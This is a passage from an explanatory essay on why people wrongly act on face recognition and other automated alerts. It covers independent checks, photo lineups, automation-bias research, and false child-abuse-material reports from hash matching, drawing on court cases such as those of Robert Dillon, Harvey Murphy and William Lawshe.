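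Even a correct fraud score may show only that a transaction was fraudulent, not who made it. In the Maryland bank case, the withdrawals were fraudulent, but Kimberlee Williams had not made them.

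## When a second check is independent of the first

In the illustrative casino, about 10 of each day's 12 alerts are false, so somebody has to check them before anyone calls the police. A check helps less if it tends to fail on the same people as the software.

A check is independent of an alert if, for an innocent person, the chance that it wrongly confirms the alert is the same whether or not the alert fired:

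P(check confirms | innocent, alert) = P(check confirms | innocent, no alert)

"Innocent" here describes anyone who does not meet the company's criterion, such as a visitor the casino never banned. Suppose guards ask for a driving licence, and 5% of innocent visitors have left theirs at home. Innocent visitors who look like a banned man are no more likely to have forgotten theirs, so the check is independent. A company can test whether a check is independent by trying it on past false alerts and on innocent people the software did not flag. If it wrongly confirms a larger share of the first group, it is not independent.

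An independent check is useful only if it confirms the guilty more often than the innocent. A coin toss is independent of a face match, but it is useless because it confirms both half the time.

Repeating a check does not make it independent. The same software will give the same two photographs the same score every time. A check by someone more senior, or by a human instead of a machine, is not independent either if that person relies on the same evidence.

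### Comparing faces after a face search

A guard who compares a flagged visitor with the photograph on the banned list is not making an independent check, even if nobody has told him about the alert. The software has already searched 10,000 visitors for the ones who look most like somebody on the list. The innocent people he sees are therefore lookalikes, and he will mistake them for banned people more often than he would ordinary visitors. Knowing about the alert may also sway him.

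Suppose the guard confirms 95% of the day's 1.8 true alerts, or 1.71. If he also wrongly confirms 5% of the 10 false alerts, or 0.5, then 77% of the alerts he confirms are right. If he instead confirms 40% of the false alerts, or 4, because the faces are lookalikes, only 30% are right. A casino that tested him on random pairs of faces might measure the 5% error rate and miss the 40% rate for lookalikes.

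Both of these rates are assumptions, but even professionals make many mistakes with unfamiliar faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers in Sydney compared people standing at their desks with photographs on a laptop, and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. At that rate, about 55% of the casino's confirmed alerts would be right. The officers had on average more than eight years' experience, but the longest-serving did no better than the newest. The task was also fairly easy, because the researchers chose each impostor's photograph from only 17 people of the same sex.

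*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a later experiment that used lookalikes found by software. Participants saw a passport photograph and the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. Half of the lists included an older picture of the same person. Passport officers who did this work daily answered correctly 48% of the time, the same as untrained people, while specialist examiners were correct 69% of the time. These figures cannot replace the guard's 40%, because they include failures to find the right person, and choosing among eight faces is harder than judging one pair. But people had made fewer errors, about 30%, in an earlier study with ten faces that humans had selected from a much smaller set. The researchers concluded that lookalikes chosen by software are easier to mistake for the right person.

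Better software can make the reviewer's task harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* cites a study by Clothier and colleagues in which examiners did worse with lists of faces from a newer, more accurate algorithm because the wrong faces were more convincing. A more accurate system should produce fewer false alerts, but reviewers will find the remaining ones harder to catch.

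### Photo lineups built around a match

A witness who saw the crime may offer new evidence. In the United States, police usually show the witness six photographs, one of the suspect and five of "fillers", people they know to be innocent. The fillers protect an innocent suspect because a witness who guesses will usually pick one of them. They give this protection only if the suspect resembles the offender no more than the fillers do.

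A face search undermines that protection. A falsely matched suspect is in the lineup because he looks like the offender, but police often choose fillers for looking like the suspect. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in Porcha Woodruff's case, quotes an expert report by Margaret Bull Kovera on the arrest of Robert Williams. Software had picked Williams's photograph from millions, and a detective had chosen the fillers from photographs the police had saved. Kovera considered it "highly probable" that Williams looked more like the thief than any filler did. Detroit's police chief acknowledged in 2023 that going straight from a face search to a lineup could taint the lineup in this way.

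*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* reports an experiment in which 104 participants learned a man's face by sorting photographs, took a minute's break, and then looked at six photographs one at a time. In some lineups, the researchers replaced the man with the most similar face that software could find among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots.

| Mugshots searched | Participants who picked the innocent lookalike | Share expected if all six photographs were equally tempting |
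|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 7% |
| 24,000 | 20% | 10% |

The last column divides the share of participants who picked anyone by six, which gives the rate at which they would have picked the lookalike if mistakes were spread evenly. They picked him only a little more often than that with the smallest database, but about twice as often with the largest. Participants who picked somebody were slightly more confident with the 24,000-image database than with the 5,000-image one, though not clearly more confident than with the smallest.

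When the right man was in the lineup, participants picked him about 54% of the time. They were therefore more than six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as a lookalike from the smallest database, but less than three times as likely when the lookalike came from the largest. The exact numbers may not carry over to real cases, because all the faces were of Black men and real witnesses wait much longer than a minute. But police databases are far larger; the search that led to Robert Williams covered 49 million photographs.

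### Robert Dillon and Harvey Murphy

The evidence against Dillon looked like two separate identifications. His *First Amended Complaint* alleges that police ran a face search on photographs of a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance footage. A sergeant at the sheriff's office reported a "93% match on facial features". More than two months after the incident, an officer showed six photographs to a restaurant manager, who wrote that she was 100% sure Dillon was the man. The warrant application noted that she had picked the same person as the face search.

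The manager had been busy that night and had not followed what the man said to the child. But she knew him as a regular customer, and people are usually very good at recognising faces they know well, which would normally make her a better witness than a stranger. However, she had seen him only "several times", and the lineup consisted of a lookalike and five men chosen, according to the complaint, to resemble Dillon. The police never showed the photographs to the girl he had approached.

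Better evidence was available. A search of licence plate records found nothing, and that result was independent of the match. But it was weak evidence that Dillon was not there, because he could have avoided the cameras or travelled without his own car. The restaurant's order records could have both cleared Dillon and identified the real suspect, who apparently ordered online or through an app. His order may have been linked to a phone number, email address or payment card. The complaint alleges that police never asked for these records.

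Dillon also told the investigating officer that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Checking the footage for the scar would have been largely independent of the first check, even though the scar is on his face, because someone who looks like Dillon is not much more likely than anyone else to have the same scar. The footage might have been too poor to show it.

Two armed men robbed a Sunglass Hut in Houston in January 2022. In FOX 26's *Man suing Macy's, Sunglass Hut for $10 million following false arrest*, Harvey Murphy's lawyer says that Sunglass Hut took its video to the department store Macy's, which identified one robber as Murphy. According to Murphy's lawsuit, as Law & Crime describes it, the head of security at Sunglass Hut's parent company gave detectives Murphy's name and said he had robbed the same shop and a nearby Macy's before. An employee then picked Murphy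 from a photo lineup.

The history of similar robberies and the witness may not have been independent of the match. If the companies had also linked Murphy to the earlier robberies by his face, as his lawyer's account suggests, the history added little. The lineup had the same weakness as Dillon's, and the employee who viewed it may also have been influenced beforehand. In Androvett's *Man Sues Sunglass Hut, Macy's over False Imprisonment, Sexual Assault*, Murphy's lawyers say that the company's security team met her before she saw the photographs, and the lawsuit claims that she was "prepped". If the team told her whom it suspected, she may have been repeating the company's accusation.

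Murphy's lawyers say he was in a Sacramento jail on unrelated charges during the robbery in Texas, Retail Customer Experience reports. Jail custody records are an independent check because they don't depend on whether he resembles the robber. Police arrested Murphy in October 2023, and he was released about two weeks later, after his alibi was confirmed, according to Fortune (2024). He alleges that he was sexually assaulted in jail. He is not on the ACLU's list of fifteen.

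### Harder cases

Sometimes the person who picks from a lineup has not seen the crime. Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, points out that the witness in Robert Williams's case was a security guard who had not been there. Someone who has only watched the video is comparing much the same images as the software did. The video may add evidence if it shows the thief's height or walk, but recognising the face again adds little.

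A second algorithm may catch errors that come from a quirk of the first. It is less likely to catch a false match between two people who really look alike, and if it uses the same blurred photograph, it lacks the same detail. Its error rate on ordinary pairs of faces is therefore too optimistic, and the useful figure is how often it accepts pairs that the first algorithm wrongly matched.

A supervisor who hears only a summary, as Jager's sergeant did, adds no evidence of his own. Comparing the two men's heights would have been an independent check because it would have added evidence, regardless of the rank of the person who did it.

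Fingerprints are independent of a face match because people who look alike do not have similar fingerprints, and people with similar fingerprints do not look alike. Fitzgerald gives the example of Brandon Mayfield, an American whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. His face did not resemble the real bomber's, so a lineup would have been a reasonable check, but a second comparison of the same prints would not. The same kind of evidence can be independent of one alert but not of another.

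The check must also test the fact in dispute. Taking Killinger's fingerprints helped because the dispute was about his name. Unless the police had a print from the offender, taking Dillon's would only have confirmed that he was Dillon, which nobody doubted.

Phone and work records are usually independent of a face match, although people do not always have their phones with them. These records may not be independent of a fraud alert. If a thief opens a bank account and a phone contract in somebody else's name, the bank and phone records will both name the victim, so the phone records will seem to confirm the bank's.

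Identity papers are a partly independent check on a face recognition alert. The name, height and official record behind a licence do not depend on whether its owner resembles a banned man. But Jager relied on comparing the licence photograph with the banned man's, which repeats the test of resemblance. Papers can also clear the wrong person, because people often fail to notice a borrowed licence. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Most people who show a licence are its real owner, so guards and police officers may miss impostors for the same reason.

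### Why partial independence still helps

Few checks are perfectly independent, but many are still useful. The guard who accepts 40% of lookalikes still doubles the share of alerts that are right, from 15% to 30%. People also judge faces somewhat differently from software. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, 177 people and ten face recognition networks disagreed strikingly about which pairs of different people looked alike. A careful reviewer should therefore catch some of the software's mistakes, and a specialist examiner more.

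Treating a partly independent check as fully independent is dangerous, especially when there are several checks. Suppose a second guard reviews the alerts that the first has confirmed. Like the first, he confirms 95% of true alerts and would confirm 40% of the day's false alerts if he reviewed them all. If his mistakes were unrelated to the first guard's, half of the alerts that both confirmed would be right. But the faces that fooled the first guard are the closest lookalikes. If the second guard confirms 80% of those, only 34% of the remaining alerts are right, barely better than after one review. If the casino replaced the second guard with an independent check that confirmed 95% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, the share would rise to 89%.

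A partly independent check is useful for discarding alerts, because a guard who sees that two faces differ has a good reason to stop. Passing such a check is a much weaker reason to arrest somebody. A lineup can even do harm if a confident witness turns a doubtful match into a sworn statement, which a judge may count as separate evidence.

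## Why people downstream defer to an alert

A guard or officer defers to an alert when they accept a match they would have rejected, or investigated further, without it. Confirming a false alert may not be deference, because the software picks out lookalikes, and someone who had never heard of the alert might also mistake the two faces for the same person. To measure deference, researchers need to know how often people misjudge the same faces without an alert.

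Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, gave 801 untrained volunteers twelve pairs of faces each. Nine of the pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm would wrongly match, but the volunteers did not see the algorithm's verdict. They accepted fewer than 10% of the false matches that an algorithm makes only at a loose threshold, and more than 20% of those it still makes at a strict one. The photographs were clear and well lit, and most pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers readier to say "different". The error rates would probably be higher with footage from a shop or casino.

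Some confirmations that look like deference are therefore ordinary mistakes in matching faces. The others have six main explanations, each of which suggests a different test.

| Explanation | Why someone accepts the alert | Test that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A computer produced it | Present the same verdict as a computer's and as a person's |
| Authority of a precise number | "98%" sounds like a measurement | Change the score but not the faces |
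| Context effects | Knowing the expected answer changes how the evidence looks | Add a suggestive fact that has nothing to do with the face |
| Workload | Checking takes time or energy that the person lacks | Vary the time allowed |
| Unequal blame | Releasing a guilty person would bring more trouble than holding an innocent one | Vary the penalty for each mistake |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Somebody else has surely checked, or will | Vary how many other people seem to be checking |

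The test for automation bias is narrower than the usual sense of the term, because it depends on whether people would have followed a human just as readily.

### A verdict from a computer or from a person

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, ran this test with 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of the 343 who could recognise celebrities. Everyone judged the same twelve difficult pairs of faces. One group saw only the faces, while the others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", and were told that either a computer or a human had chosen it. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw the wrong label.

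| Label | Different people accepted as the same | Same person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels might have distracted people from the faces, or they might have changed how much resemblance people demanded before saying "same". Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such judgements, can separate the two. It converts each percentage into a z score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart:

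d′ = z(same person recognised) − z(different people accepted)

The criterion, which measures how much resemblance people require, is minus half the sum of the same two scores. For pairs labelled "same person", the z scores are 0.58 and −0.67, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.25 and a criterion of about 0.05. For pairs labelled "different people", the z scores are 0.41 and −0.95, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.36 and a criterion of about 0.27. Only the difference in criterion exceeds the margin of error. The volunteers could still tell faces apart about as well as before, but they accepted less resemblance when the faces were labelled "same person".

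It made almost no difference whether the volunteers were told that a computer or a person had made the identification. Switching the label from "different people" to "same person" raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points when the label came from a computer and by 8.3 when it came from a human, even though 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's identifications distrusted them and only 8% of those asked about computers distrusted computers. If police officers react in the same way, leaving the software out of a report will not make them more careful. The message that somebody had "recognized" Kimberlee Williams was probably as persuasive to the Maryland detectives as a computer's verdict, and it omitted the software's role, which was a reason to doubt the match.

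The effect was also fairly small. The "same person" label raised the share of false pairs that volunteers accepted from 19% with no label to 25%. A real alert may be more persuasive, since the labels in the study were wrong half the time and officers usually expect software to do much better.

Professionals may give computers more weight than the volunteers did. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, including lawyers, paralegals and judges. In an experiment about issuing warrants based on face recognition, respondents relied on an algorithm's advice more than on that of an anonymous informant or an eyewitness. When deciding sentence length, they relied on an algorithm about as much as on a judge, and less than on a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer. They used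 the algorithms' advice despite voicing misgivings about algorithms.

The experiment on warrants comes closest of these to the decision a magistrate makes. However, trusting an algorithm more than an anonymous informant is not necessarily a mistake. Respondents would have shown automation bias if they had followed the algorithm against better evidence, such as a valid licence in another name.

### Ranks, scores and criminal records

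Fingerprint examiners have worked with computer searches for much longer than most police have used face recognition. The computer lists similar prints, with the most similar at the top, and the examiner decides whether any of them matches. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, added 3,680 such lists to the normal casework of 23 examiners. Each list held fifteen prints. If a list contained the matching print, the researchers had moved that print up or down.

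When the examiners made false identifications, they more often chose prints near the top of the computer's list, even when the right print was further down. The computer's scores for the matching prints did not affect them. The examiners were specialists doing their own jobs, so expertise did not protect them from being influenced by the order of the list.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested whether match scores affect how people judge faces. They showed 149 online volunteers a picture of a robber and three men whom a face search had supposedly found, all of them presumably innocent. The men carried scores of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. Volunteers rated the man with 98 as most similar to the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for the man with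 90 and 3.2 for the man with 84. But when they had to identify the robber, they picked the three men about equally often. Even the difference in ratings may be due to the order of the list rather than the scores, since the man with the highest score always came first, and the fingerprint examiners had favoured the top of the list.

In a second task, the volunteers saw three other men, each with a line of biography instead of a score. One had convictions for similar crimes, one was already in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The biographies were again assigned to the faces at random. Of the volunteers who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 26% the prisoner and 23% the veteran.

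A criminal record therefore swayed the volunteers more than a score did, but race may account for some of the difference. The men in the first task were white and those in the second were Black. Most of the volunteers were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare. Many volunteers also read carelessly. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen, which may be why so many picked a man with a perfect alibi.

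Company alerts often come with a history of alleged wrongdoing. Everyone on a casino's barred list is there because of something the casino says they did. According to Harvey Murphy's lawsuit, detectives were given his name and told that he had robbed the same shop before. If the match is wrong, the history belongs to somebody else, but it may still make the innocent person look more like the offender.

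Similarity scores seem to influence how police respond to alerts. *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, describes more than 85 hours of observation during police trials of live face recognition in London and South Wales between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned passers-by for people on a watchlist, and officers in a van judged each alert before colleagues stopped anyone. Trainers in South Wales told officers to ignore the scores and look at the faces, but officers there still seemed to be influenced by the scores and often read them aloud. In several London cases, a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. Some officers also considered the offence that had put the person on the watchlist, although it is no guide to the person's appearance.

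Seeing a numerical score can also make people more cautious. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, two groups of Londoners, 54 and 56 people, judged 160 pairs of faces with help from software that got every pair right. One group saw a score between 0 and 1 and knew that the threshold was 0.5, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups told faces apart equally well, but the people who saw no score leaned more towards answering "match". Those who saw scores changed their minds less when the score was close to the threshold.

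A score helped these people because they knew the scale and saw how the score varied from one pair to the next. Officer Jager was impressed by the "100% match", but he had no scale or other scores to compare it with, so to him it was effectively just a verdict that sounded scientific.

### Haste, difficulty and boredom

Most people check less carefully when they are short of time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 online volunteers 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. The volunteers said whether the faces matched, saw the software's answer and then answered again. They knew the software was right 92.3% of the time.

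Volunteers relied on the software more when rushed, changing their answers on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. It is unclear whether rushing also made them accept more of its mistakes. On pairs the software got wrong, seeing its verdict cut their accuracy by 44% after two seconds and 31% after ten, but this difference could be chance because there were only two such pairs for each time limit.

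Uncertainty had a clearer effect than time. The software's mistakes turned a right answer into a wrong one 33% of the time when the volunteer's first answer was a guess, but only 7% of the time when the volunteer had been certain. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, similarly found that an algorithm's verdict swayed people more when the faces were masked. Blurred security footage should have a similar effect, because it also gives the reviewer less visual information.

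In London, officers went long stretches without an alert, and Fussey and colleagues suggest that the tedium made them more willing to act when one came. Officers could also be rushed. Once, the radios failed, so the officer judging the alert personally ran across Leicester Square after the man, having had almost no time to compare the pictures. The man's eyes turned out to be a different colour from the wanted man's, and he lacked the wanted man's moles.

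However, haste does not explain the best-documented arrests. Jager had the two licences for about 20 minutes before he called his sergeant, and the investigation of Robert Dillon took more than two months. Heavy caseloads may have discouraged detectives from looking for more evidence, but a laboratory task that lasts seconds cannot test whether they did.

### When people overrule the software

People also reject good advice from computers. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for trusting an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the software's help raised volunteers' accuracy from 65% to 79%, but they would have scored 92% if they had accepted every result. None of the 110 Londoners scored 100%, although their software made no mistakes and they had heard that it was more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

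These results show that people don't obey software blindly, but overruling it protects innocent people only if reviewers do so when it is wrong. Hua's volunteers rejected many of the software's correct verdicts, yet they also switched from some of their own right answers to its wrong ones.

Experiments with citizens and civil servants have found little sign of automation bias. In a Dutch experiment, citizens assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a human or an algorithm. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation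 bias nor an ethnic pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more cautious.

In a similar test, 124 Dutch police officers taking part in a survey experiment received recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. They showed confirmation bias, tending to follow the recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. Explaining how the system had reached its advice did not make them trust it more.

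Confirmation bias offers less protection against a false face match than against other bad advice. A prediction about a teacher can plainly contradict the rest of the file, but a false face match usually looks right. So an officer who trusts only the alerts that match what he sees will accept many false ones and feel that he has checked them.

British officers overruled many live alerts. During the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the South Wales system produced 2,632 alerts, and officers found 78 (3%) credible. At the other South Wales events that Fussey and colleagues list, officers accepted 80 of 268 (about 30%). London officers accepted 26 of 42, although identity checks confirmed at most nine.

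The share of alerts that officers accept does not by itself measure deference, because the Cardiff alerts may have been worse. Many of the watchlist photographs there were poor. The number of alerts probably mattered too. Officers could not have stopped 2,632 people, and those who see one obvious mistake after another soon learn to expect more. One South Wales officer grew less trusting after a run of bad alerts, and London officers rejected slightly more alerts after seeing one fail. Alerts were rare in London, though, and briefings had described the system as "100% effective" at spotting people on the list.

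Officers' stated views of the technology are a poor guide to how they will treat an alert. *Policing faces* (Urquhart and Miranda, 2021) found concern and scepticism about live face recognition among 26 frontline British officers. But the American professionals in Kennedy's survey were also sceptical, yet took the algorithm's advice.

### Blame and shared responsibility

Somebody can act on an alert without believing it. Suppose an officer cares only about avoiding blame. Let p be the probability that the person in front of him is the wanted one, R the blame for releasing the right person, and H the blame for holding the wrong one. Holding the person is the safer choice for the officer when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when:

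p > H ÷ (H + R)

If releasing a guilty person would bring four times as much blame as holding an innocent one, the officer will hold anyone who is more than 20% likely to be guilty. In the casino example, about 30% of the alerts a guard confirmed were right. The officer would therefore arrest everyone the guard sent him, while correctly believing that most were innocent.

Testing this explanation would require asking officers how likely they think the alert is to be right, and then varying the penalties. None of the experiments on face matching software described here did so. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* had no rewards or penalties for right and wrong answers, and it cautions that small cash prizes in a laboratory may not imitate decisions with real consequences.

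The known cases offer only hints. Jager booked Killinger despite some doubt about his identity, but he also believed the law required it, which is a different reason from fear of blame.

Diffusion of responsibility is just as hard to prove, but it could happen at many points between the company and the court. An officer can assume that the guards have checked the match, a sergeant that the officer has, and a magistrate that both have. Each could pass the case on in good faith without anyone having looked for independent evidence. Jager, for example, expected the jail to find out who Killinger was.

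The closest thing to a test comes from the vans in London, where two officers usually judged each alert. Whenever they disagreed about whether to intervene, they intervened. A second reviewer gives an innocent person no protection if every disagreement leads to an intervention. In South Wales, officers who disagreed did not always intervene, so having two reviewers does not by itself cause the problem. The London officers may have intervened because they shared responsibility, or because they thought an unnecessary stop was a smaller mistake than letting a violent suspect walk past.

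A mistake can also get worse as a case passes from one person to the next, even if everyone takes full responsibility. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, a review of research on forensic errors, describes Itiel Dror's argument that small biases early in an investigation can "cascade" and "snowball". The same could happen with a company alert, because the guard's decision becomes context for the officer, whose report becomes context for the prosecutor. If people assume that others have checked, making one named person responsible for checking might help. If earlier conclusions distort what people see, that person would also need to examine the evidence before hearing those conclusions.

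### Police who receive a company's alert

The best-supported explanation is that knowing the expected answer changes people's judgement. This happened to working fingerprint examiners and to volunteers comparing faces. It does not require an officer to have any special respect for computers, so a guard who says "that's him" could have the same effect. However, the evidence that a verdict or a criminal record sways people comparing faces comes only from paid volunteers, and few police officers who answer calls from shops and casinos have a fingerprint examiner's training.

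Automation bias in the broad sense is also likely, but the choice of participants in studies may exaggerate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks and so rewards speed. The evidence was much weaker or absent when specialists did a task from their own work. That finding may not apply to patrol officers, who are usually not specialists in comparing strangers' faces.

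Scores did not change whom people identified in the experiments with fingerprint examiners and simulated face searches, but observers in London saw scores influence decisions. Time pressure made volunteers rely more on software, which could matter when an officer has to decide on the spot. Unequal blame and diffusion of responsibility fit the known cases, but the only evidence for them is anecdotes and one pattern in London.

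Officers who receive a company's alert also have less chance to become sceptical than the officers in the South Wales vans. A casino's guards deal with the alerts they consider wrong and call the police about the ones they believe. So the officer never sees most of the false alerts, and a guard has already believed the ones he does see. If he arrests the wrong person, he may not find out for months, if at all. An officer could answer dozens of such calls and conclude, as Jager did, that the software was very good.

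## Platform reports of child abuse images that no person had viewed

The guards in Reno looked at Jason Killinger before they called the police, but an online platform may report a user for storing child sexual abuse material without any employee having opened the file. Software matches the file to one on a list, fills in a report and sends it, so a detective may be the first person to see the user's copy. Such a match is usually far more reliable than a face match, but the report can still be wrong if the listed image was mislabeled.

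### From an upload to a detective

US law requires platforms to report apparent child abuse material they know of, but not to look for it. This is because a company that searched its users' files on the government's orders might count as the government's agent, and the Constitution would then require it to get a warrant. Many platforms scan voluntarily.

Platforms look for known images by hashing. A program turns each file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of images that somebody has already identified as abuse. With an exact hash, any change to the file changes the string, so a match means that the two files are almost certainly identical. Other hashes still match after small changes, such as cropping, so that users cannot escape detection by making minor edits. To find images that are not yet on a list, platforms use classifiers, which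 are programs trained on labelled pictures to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. A classifier produces a score, which has the same weaknesses as a fraud score.

Some companies build their own lists, and many also use one from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit with duties set by Congress. *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc*, a 2025 ruling by the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises testimony about how NCMEC labels images. Two analysts must view an image and agree before it goes on the list. They tag it "apparent" if it meets the federal definition and clearly shows a child, and "unconfirmed" if the sexual activity seems to meet the definition but the person's age is uncertain. NCMEC does not regard either tag as definitive and expects police to make their own assessment.

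The company sends its report to NCMEC's CyberTipline on a form that has a field for whether the company viewed the entire file. NCMEC estimates the user's location, often from the IP address, and forwards the report to police, typically through a regional task force on internet crimes against children.

The reporting process can run without a human. In October 2020, Google's software flagged videos that a Washington man, Stephen Johnson, had stored in his account. In *United States v. Johnson*, Pan (2026) writes for the federal appeals court in Washington that the software sent 19 reports covering about 220 files. NCMEC's computers processed the reports and passed them to a task force in Virginia, which referred the case to the Washington police. In December, detective Thomas Sullivan opened three or four of the videos, which no one at Google had viewed. They showed child abuse, and Johnson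 was later sentenced to 90 months in prison.

### A good match to a bad label

Courts have quoted very high figures for the accuracy of hash matching. *United States v. Brillhart* (Newsom, 2026), another appeals court opinion, cites estimates that the chance of two different files sharing a hash is less than one in a billion, or even one in nine quintillion.

These figures describe exact hashes. Google's tool for videos flags a file if any part of it matches part of a listed video, even if it has been slightly modified. Thacker (2026), in *United States v. Lowers*, criticises prosecutors for offering no evidence of how often Google's own algorithm matches files that are not identical. At the hearing, the government's lawyer cited one in 9.2 quintillion, then conceded that no expert in the case had supplied that figure.

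Even a perfect match shows only that two files are the same. People judge whether the listed file shows a child, and they can be wrong. Thacker cites a case in which Facebook reported a match to "apparent" abuse material, but the images did not meet the federal definition.

One wrong label can also affect many people, because the software flags every user who has a copy. Suppose a list contains a million images, and one in 1,000 is really a legal picture of an adult. If each legal picture is in ten times as many accounts as each illegal one, about 1% of matches will be false, even if the matching software makes no mistakes.

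A second company's report of the same image may not confirm the first. If NCMEC's list mislabels an image, two companies that use the list will both repeat the error, and a detective could mistake this for corroboration. According to William Lawshe, a Florida man who sued over two such reports, images can also get onto the lists through reports from police. Police could then receive their own earlier judgement back as a company's finding.

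### William Lawshe

Lawshe was an officer with Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission. He kept legal adult pornography in cloud storage that he rented from Verizon and that Synchronoss, a contractor, operated. The account of the reports below comes from his complaint, which the court had to assume was true when it ruled on the companies' motion to dismiss.

On October 29, 2022, Synchronoss reported one of Lawshe's pictures because it matched an image tagged "apparent". On January 25, 2023, it reported a second, which matched an image tagged "unconfirmed". Both reports went out automatically, but the second stated that Synchronoss had viewed the whole file, that the picture was not publicly available and that it showed a prepubescent child. Lawshe says that all three statements were false. The second picture showed an adult and carried the watermark of a public website.

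The sheriff's office arrested him on April 12, 2023, on three counts of possession, and he resigned before his employer could dismiss him, according to First Coast News' *FWC officer faces charges for child pornography, St Johns Sheriff's Office says*. Prosecutors dropped the charges that December. His lawyers said they had obtained evidence that "conclusively" proved his innocence, according to News4Jax's *FWC officer facing child porn charges in St. Johns County* (2023).

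Lawshe says that anyone who glanced at the pictures would have seen adults. Pfefferkorn, in *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit*, asks why, in that case, he was arrested. One possibility is that the model's age was hard to judge, as the "unconfirmed" tag suggested. Another is that the report influenced whoever looked next. An officer who has read that a company viewed the picture and saw a prepubescent child may be more likely to mistake a young-looking adult for a child. The watermark offered a better check than judging age by appearance, because it could lead police to the publisher, and US producers of pornography must keep proof of their performers' ages.

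Lawshe sued Verizon and Synchronoss for defamation and for disclosing his private files. Federal law generally protects companies from lawsuits over the reports it requires them to make, but not if they acted with "actual malice", which includes reckless disregard for the truth. In February 2025 the court treated his two pictures differently:

| | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC's tag | "Apparent" | "Unconfirmed" |
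| Did the companies have to report it? | Yes | Not on the tag alone |
| Were they immune? | Yes, although the report was wrong | No |

The court reasoned that the law protects mistaken reports but not unfounded ones. The companies could tell from an "unconfirmed" tag only that someone at NCMEC had been unable to establish a crime. The court added that even if the companies had been required to report the second picture, falsely claiming to have viewed it could amount to actual malice.

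Verizon asked the court to reconsider. It said that NCMEC does not tell it which images are "unconfirmed", according to *Can Providers Be Sued for Mistaken CSAM Reports*, by the law firm Perkins Coie. If so, Verizon acted on NCMEC's list without knowing which images NCMEC's analysts had recorded doubts about.

The ruling no longer has legal force. Pfefferkorn reports that the parties settled in January 2026 and asked the court to vacate its order, which it did on February 2. No court decided whether Lawshe's allegations were true. A month later, the court in Thacker used a footnote to interpret the reporting duty more broadly, covering images that "may or may not" show abuse but appear to. "Apparent" therefore means "clearly a child" on NCMEC's list and "possibly a child" in that court's reading of the law, so an officer who sees the word in a report needs to know which meaning is intended.

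### The fathers Google reported

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described two fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, who had photographed their young sons' genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs, and Google closed the fathers' accounts and reported them. Police investigated both men and cleared them. The San Francisco investigator obtained a warrant for the father's Google data before concluding that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the accounts.

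The fathers' photographs were new, so the problem was not a wrong label on a list. Looking at them would not have settled the matter either, because they did show a naked child, and the police had to find out why the fathers had taken them. In Lawshe's case, the question was the model's age. A human review would have helped him only if the reviewer had judged her age correctly or traced the picture.

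### When police may open the file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't restrict private companies. Under the private search doctrine, if a company searches someone's property and hands it over, police without a warrant may repeat the search but may not go beyond it.

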